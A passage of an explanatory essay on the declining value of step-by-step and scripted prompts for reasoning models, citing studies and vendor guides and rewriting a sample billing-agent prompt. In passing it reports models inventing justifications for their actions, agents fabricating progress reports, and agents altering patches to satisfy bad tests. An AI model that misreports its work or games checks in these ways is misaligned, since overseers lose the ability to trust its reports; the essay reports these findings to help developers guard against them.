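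These experiments changed the reasoning in the prompt but let the model write its own. Given invalid exemplars, the models still mostly wrote coherent solutions, so they had evidently already learned how to do the arithmetic and took from the exemplars only that they should show their working. This supports the advice not to spend much effort on an exemplar's logic. But a model may still need correct steps in its own solution, and the harder arithmetic problems discussed earlier suggest that it often does.

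### The falling value of a phrase

Later models began to write out their steps without being told to, so adding "think step by step" made less difference. *Prompting Science Report 2* (June 2025), by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School, measured how much it still helped. The researchers asked each of 198 graduate-level science questions 25 times, because a single run can be misleading. Compared with an instruction to answer directly, the step-by-step instruction improved average accuracy by 13.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither of which is a reasoning model. Part of that gain came from using direct answers as the baseline, since these models often write out some reasoning unless the prompt forbids it. The instruction could also introduce errors on questions that a model otherwise got right every time.

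Among reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini gained about three points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about three. All three took 20% to 80% longer. A three-point gain might be worth the wait on a difficult question, but it is far smaller than the 61-point gain on MultiArith in 2022.

The benefit of written reasoning also depends on the task. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) combined results from more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models. Written reasoning helped a great deal in mathematics and logic, and much less elsewhere. On a broad test of general knowledge, it made almost no difference unless the question or the answer contained an equals sign. This pattern fits the idea that written steps mainly store intermediate results, since a person would expect careful thought to help with a difficult question in law or history as well.

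Agents built on reasoning models may not need such prompts either, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet did at least as well in the household game without ReAct's think steps. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that including examples in the prompt consistently made its reasoning model R1 perform worse, and recommended describing the problem directly instead.

### Where thinking hurts people

If models think like people, written reasoning should make them do worse on tasks where deliberation makes people do worse. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tests this idea with six kinds of task from psychology on which people do worse when they deliberate or put their thoughts into words. It compares how models perform on them with and without written reasoning.

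The prediction held for three of the tasks. In the first, people see strings of letters that follow a hidden set of rules, then judge whether new strings belong. They do better by feel than by searching for the rules. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4% when it wrote out its reasoning, and o1-preview, a reasoning model, scored 36.3 percentage points below GPT-4o answering directly. The second task was recognising a face. People who describe a face in words become worse at picking it out afterwards, and all six vision models did worse with written reasoning. The third task was learning to label a set of vehicles, most of which fit a tempting rule. People who try to explain the categories learn the exceptions more slowly. GPT-4o needed about 3 passes through the list to learn every label when it answered directly, and more than 12 when it reasoned first.

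The other three predictions failed. People who explain how two statements could both be true become less likely to notice that the statements contradict each other. Written reasoning did not generally make models worse at this task, and it greatly improved GPT-4o's performance. People are better at judging how far they can tilt a glass before it spills when they imagine the movement than when they reason about it, but written reasoning made no consistent difference for models. When people choose the best of several apartments from a long series of facts, deliberating can make them lose track of the facts, but written reasoning did not make the models worse at this task.

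Liu, Geng and colleagues explain the split by asking whether the cause of the human problem also applies to a model. People and models both struggle to describe a face or a subtle pattern in words, and a model's poor description then becomes part of its input. But a model doesn't have to remember the apartments, because the facts are all in its prompt. It also presumably has no bodily sense of tilting a glass, so written reasoning has no good intuition to disrupt. On the contradictions, GPT-4o's accuracy was already close to chance when it answered directly, so it had little room to fall.

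This is a more useful way to apply psychology to models than the general assumption, since it requires a reason for each comparison. But the relevant difference is easier to name after the results are known, so the explanation would be stronger if researchers used it to predict results on new tasks. The models in this study are also now two years old.

### What the companies now recommend

The companies' advice on written steps has nearly reversed. Anthropic's older guide, *Let Claude think*, recommends step-by-step prompting and warns that there is "no way to have Claude think privately". Its *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, recommends general instructions over prescribed steps, on the grounds that asking a model to think thoroughly often produces better reasoning than a handwritten plan. Asking for written steps is now a fallback for when a model's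 built-in thinking is off.

A phrase in the prompt once decided whether a model reasoned at all, but developers can't turn off thinking on Fable 5.2. Anthropic found that telling the model to answer without deliberating did not stop it from thinking at medium effort or above. Anthropic advises developers to lower the effort setting instead, which is separate from the prompt and influences how much a model thinks.

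OpenAI changed its advice with its first reasoning models. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for models such as o3, says that the phrase "think step by step" is unnecessary and sometimes a hindrance. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* advises developers to describe the outcome, the success criteria and the limits, and to leave out the steps unless the exact path matters. It explains that older prompts spelled out the process because earlier models needed help to stay on track, and that the same detail can now narrow the model's search or make its answers mechanical. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* contains no advice on step-by-step thinking or exemplars. It covers when the model should act, ask, delegate and test, and one of its sample prompts tells the model not to stop after "proposing a plan".

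Google's advice is similar but less firm. Its *Thinking prompting guide* recommends starting with a general description of the desired result and adding explicit steps only if the first attempt fails.

Current prompting advice still compares models to people, but in a different way. Anthropic asks developers to picture a brilliant new employee who doesn't know how the office works. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* compares a reasoning model to a senior co-worker who needs only a goal, and other GPT models to a junior one who needs explicit instructions. These comparisons are about what to tell the model and assume nothing about how it will work out the rest. This makes them safer, because a new employee and a model both lack information nobody gave them.

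### Planning prompts that outlived their models

The guides are less consistent about planning. OpenAI still suggests that developers tell GPT-5.5 agents to "plan extensively" before each tool call and reflect extensively on the results. This is hard to reconcile with the advice to leave the process out of prompts for the same model.

The instruction's history may explain it. Almost the same sentence appeared in OpenAI's 2025 guide to GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model. OpenAI reported that prompting for explicit planning raised the model's pass rate on SWE-bench Verified by 4%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI publishes prompting guide for GPT-5.1*, the company later suggested such a prompt for GPT-5.1 when its reasoning is switched off. OpenAI therefore measured the benefit on a model that wrote no reasoning of its own, which doesn't establish that GPT-5.5 needs the same reminder.

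Google's *Prompt design strategies* contains a similar conflict. Google says that Gemini 2.5 and 3 generate thinking text automatically, so prompts generally don't need to ask for an outline or plan in the reply. But its sample template for Gemini 3 begins with an instruction to create a step-by-step plan and ends with a reminder to think step by step. Tom's Guide quotes Google as advising users to keep Gemini 3 prompts concise, yet Google's template for agents opens by calling the model "a very strong reasoner and planner" and lists nine things to consider before every action.

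Google says researchers found that the agent template improved performance on benchmarks where an agent has to follow a complex rulebook, but gives no figure. Besides asking for a plan, the template ranks the rules by importance, separates low-risk searches from actions with consequences, and specifies when to retry a failed call and when to change approach. Any of these could have produced the improvement. An agent following an airline's refund policy might well benefit from these instructions even if the praise in the template's first line had no effect.

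For a while, some developers also gave agents a separate thinking tool. In March 2025, Anthropic described a "think" tool that only records a thought, much like ReAct's think step. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on simulated airline customer service was 37.0% without the tool, 40.4% with it, and 57.0% when the prompt also contained examples of how to reason about airline policy. Most of the gain appeared when the examples were added, but Anthropic did not report results for the examples without the tool. By the end of 2025, it recommended the model's built-in thinking instead in most cases. That thinking can also run between tool calls, and Anthropic still suggests prompting the model to reflect on each result before it acts.

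### Examples of what?

Google and Anthropic seem to disagree about using examples in prompts. Google recommends always including them and says clear examples can even replace instructions. Anthropic also calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure, but in its *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Thariq Shihipar writes that examples of how to use a tool confine the newest models to a narrow range of possibilities.

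Much of this disagreement disappears if developers distinguish examples of the finished product from examples of the process. An example of the finished product shows things that are tedious to describe, such as the layout of a report, but the model may copy an example of the process even when another way of working would be better. Shihipar's alternative is to design tools whose options make their use clear, such as a to-do list that accepts only "pending", "in progress" and "completed".

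A sample prompt in Google's *Thinking prompting guide* shows that examples can give a model the format of an answer without ensuring that the answer is correct. It contains two short questions with short answers, about the tallest mountain and the largest ocean, and then asks for the longest river. The model replies "Amazon River", which fits the format, but most reference works give the Nile.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* recommends keeping an example if it represents a product requirement or corrects a measured problem. This agrees with the results from the household game, where examples from the wrong type of task severely hurt performance.

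### How good are the companies' figures?

The best-known measurements of shorter prompts come from AI companies. On a sample of its own coding tests, OpenAI found that leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10% to 15% while using 41% to 66% fewer tokens and costing 33% to 67% less. The company tells developers to treat these ranges as a guide to the direction of the effect, not its exact size. The leaner prompts dropped repeated instructions and examples and simplified the descriptions of tools, but the figures don't separate the effects of these changes or isolate the effect of scripted reasoning.

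Anthropic removed more than 80% of the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request, from its coding agent Claude Code for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5. Scores on its coding tests did not measurably drop, which suggests that most of the old text was unnecessary for those tests. But Anthropic moved some of the material, including its guidance on verifying code, into separate files that the agent can load when needed. Some of the old rules were also there to prevent rare disasters such as deleted files, which could become more common without lowering the average score on coding tasks.

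### Rewriting a scripted prompt

An invented example shows how the evidence applies to a single prompt. Suppose a company wants an agent to fix a fault in its billing software, and someone has written this:

> Take a deep breath and think step by step. First write that you need to understand the bug, and search for the code that calculates tax. Then write that you have found the code and need to change it next, and change it. Then write that you should double-check your work, and read the change again. Before each action, explain why you are taking it. Never alter past invoices. When you finish, summarise your thinking and confirm that the bug is fixed.

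Below it, the writer has added a solved example in which an agent corrects a misspelled button. For a current reasoning model, the prompt could become:

> Our billing software charges some customers in Norway VAT twice. Find the cause and fix it. The finance team sends the next invoices on Friday, and we must refund any customer we overcharge. The work is done when a new test based on the attached invoice fails on the old code and passes on the new code, and the existing billing tests still pass. If the new test doesn't match the customer's complaint, correct the test before you change the code again. You can read and edit the billing code, run its tests and read past invoices. Don't change the invoice file format. If you can't reproduce the fault, or can't fix it within these limits, stop and report what you found. In your report, give the test result that supports each claim and list any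 check you couldn't run.

Prompts for reasoning models can leave out "take a deep breath" and "think step by step" because, in the Wharton tests, such instructions had little benefit for these models and clearly slowed their responses. With a model that doesn't reason by default, it would make sense to keep a short request to work through the problem first.

The scripted thoughts are a greater risk than the phrase. The old prompt has the agent write that it has found the code, whether or not it has. If the search turned up the wrong function, that false sentence would become part of the input for the next action. Such inserted text misled the agents in the household game and the file-moving task. Those agents ran on small models. A stronger model might notice the error, but it gains nothing from a sentence written before the search.

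The misspelled button example is removed because it comes from another type of task and shows a fix that needs no test. If the company wanted its bug reports in a particular layout, a sample report would be a good replacement.

The rewritten prompt no longer gives an order of steps, but it still makes reproducing the fault and validating the fix conditions for success. In the coding-agent tests by Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, the order of the plan mattered little, but some agents did worse when the plan left out one of these checks, and all did worse without a plan. The rewrite includes the sentence about correcting the test because some agents kept changing a patch to satisfy a bad test. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues did not try a prompt that stated the checks without an order, so that part of the rewrite is inferred from their results.

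The company enforces "Never alter past invoices" by giving the agent read-only access. An instruction in a prompt is a weak safeguard against an action that nobody can undo. In the planning study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, for example, agents rarely checked the current state, although the prompt advised them to.

The old prompt also asks for an explanation before each action and a summary of the agent's thinking. These could give false reassurance, because a model can leave out what influenced it or invent a justification, as in the experiments with hints and steered tool calls. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* also warns that instructions to reproduce the model's reasoning in its reply can trigger a refusal, so the request may not work on some models.

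Test results are better evidence of whether the fault is gone. Anthropic reports that telling Fable 5 to check each progress claim against a tool result "nearly eliminated" invented status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. This is the company's own finding, and it published no figure. Even without that effect, the instruction would let a person compare the report with the test record. Anthropic also finds that separate verifying agents, which haven't seen the history of the work, tend to outperform a model that criticises its own output. A verifier that runs the tests itself also has new information, which the unhelpful reviewers in the planning study lacked.

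The first paragraph gives the reason for the request, and Anthropic says that giving a reason tends to improve Fable 5's work. There is little evidence that permission to stop helps. The agents in the planning study had the same option and seldom used it on impossible tasks. The new test probably offers more protection, because an agent that can't make it fail on the old code has a concrete sign that something is wrong.

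A developer should still compare the two prompts on old faults with known fixes. OpenAI advises removing one group of instructions at a time and repeating the same tests, which would show whether the removed instructions had been useful. Each fault needs several runs because an agent's results can vary between runs.

### When to keep the script

Sometimes the user cares about the procedure as well as the result. A bank has to confirm a caller's identity before it reveals a balance, and revealing the balance first is a failure even if the caller turns out to be genuine. OpenAI's advice against specifying steps makes an exception for when the exact path matters, and Anthropic suggests numbered steps when order or completeness is important.

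Writing the order down may not be enough, because agents in the coding tests often worked in their usual way instead. The bank could withhold the tool that looks up balances until another program has confirmed the caller's identity. Developers can also split the work into separate calls to the model, which Anthropic still recommends for inspecting intermediate results or enforcing a particular order.

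A script is also useful when it contains knowledge the model can't work out. Anthropic advises programmers to spend most of a project's instruction file on the pitfalls in their own code, such as a rule that all type definitions belong in one file. Even a highly capable billing agent can't infer that the finance team freezes its accounts on the last Thursday of the month, so it has to be told when to stop making changes.

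Explicit steps may still improve answers from small models and models without built-in reasoning, but they don't always help. Two of the weaker models that Kargupta and colleagues tested got worse when given a detailed reasoning structure. With such models, it is sensible to try a short procedure first and then run a few tests to see whether a longer one helps.

Anthropic goes back to strict rules when mistakes could do serious harm. For applications that might answer questions about children's medicine, it supplies instructions that developers should copy exactly. Under these instructions, the model takes a dose from the product's label, never from memory, and sends the person to a pharmacist or doctor if it can't find the label. Under another set of instructions, for agents that handle money, the model prepares a payment but a person releases it. Anthropic adds that this text only guides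 the model, so a person should approve every call to a tool that can move money.
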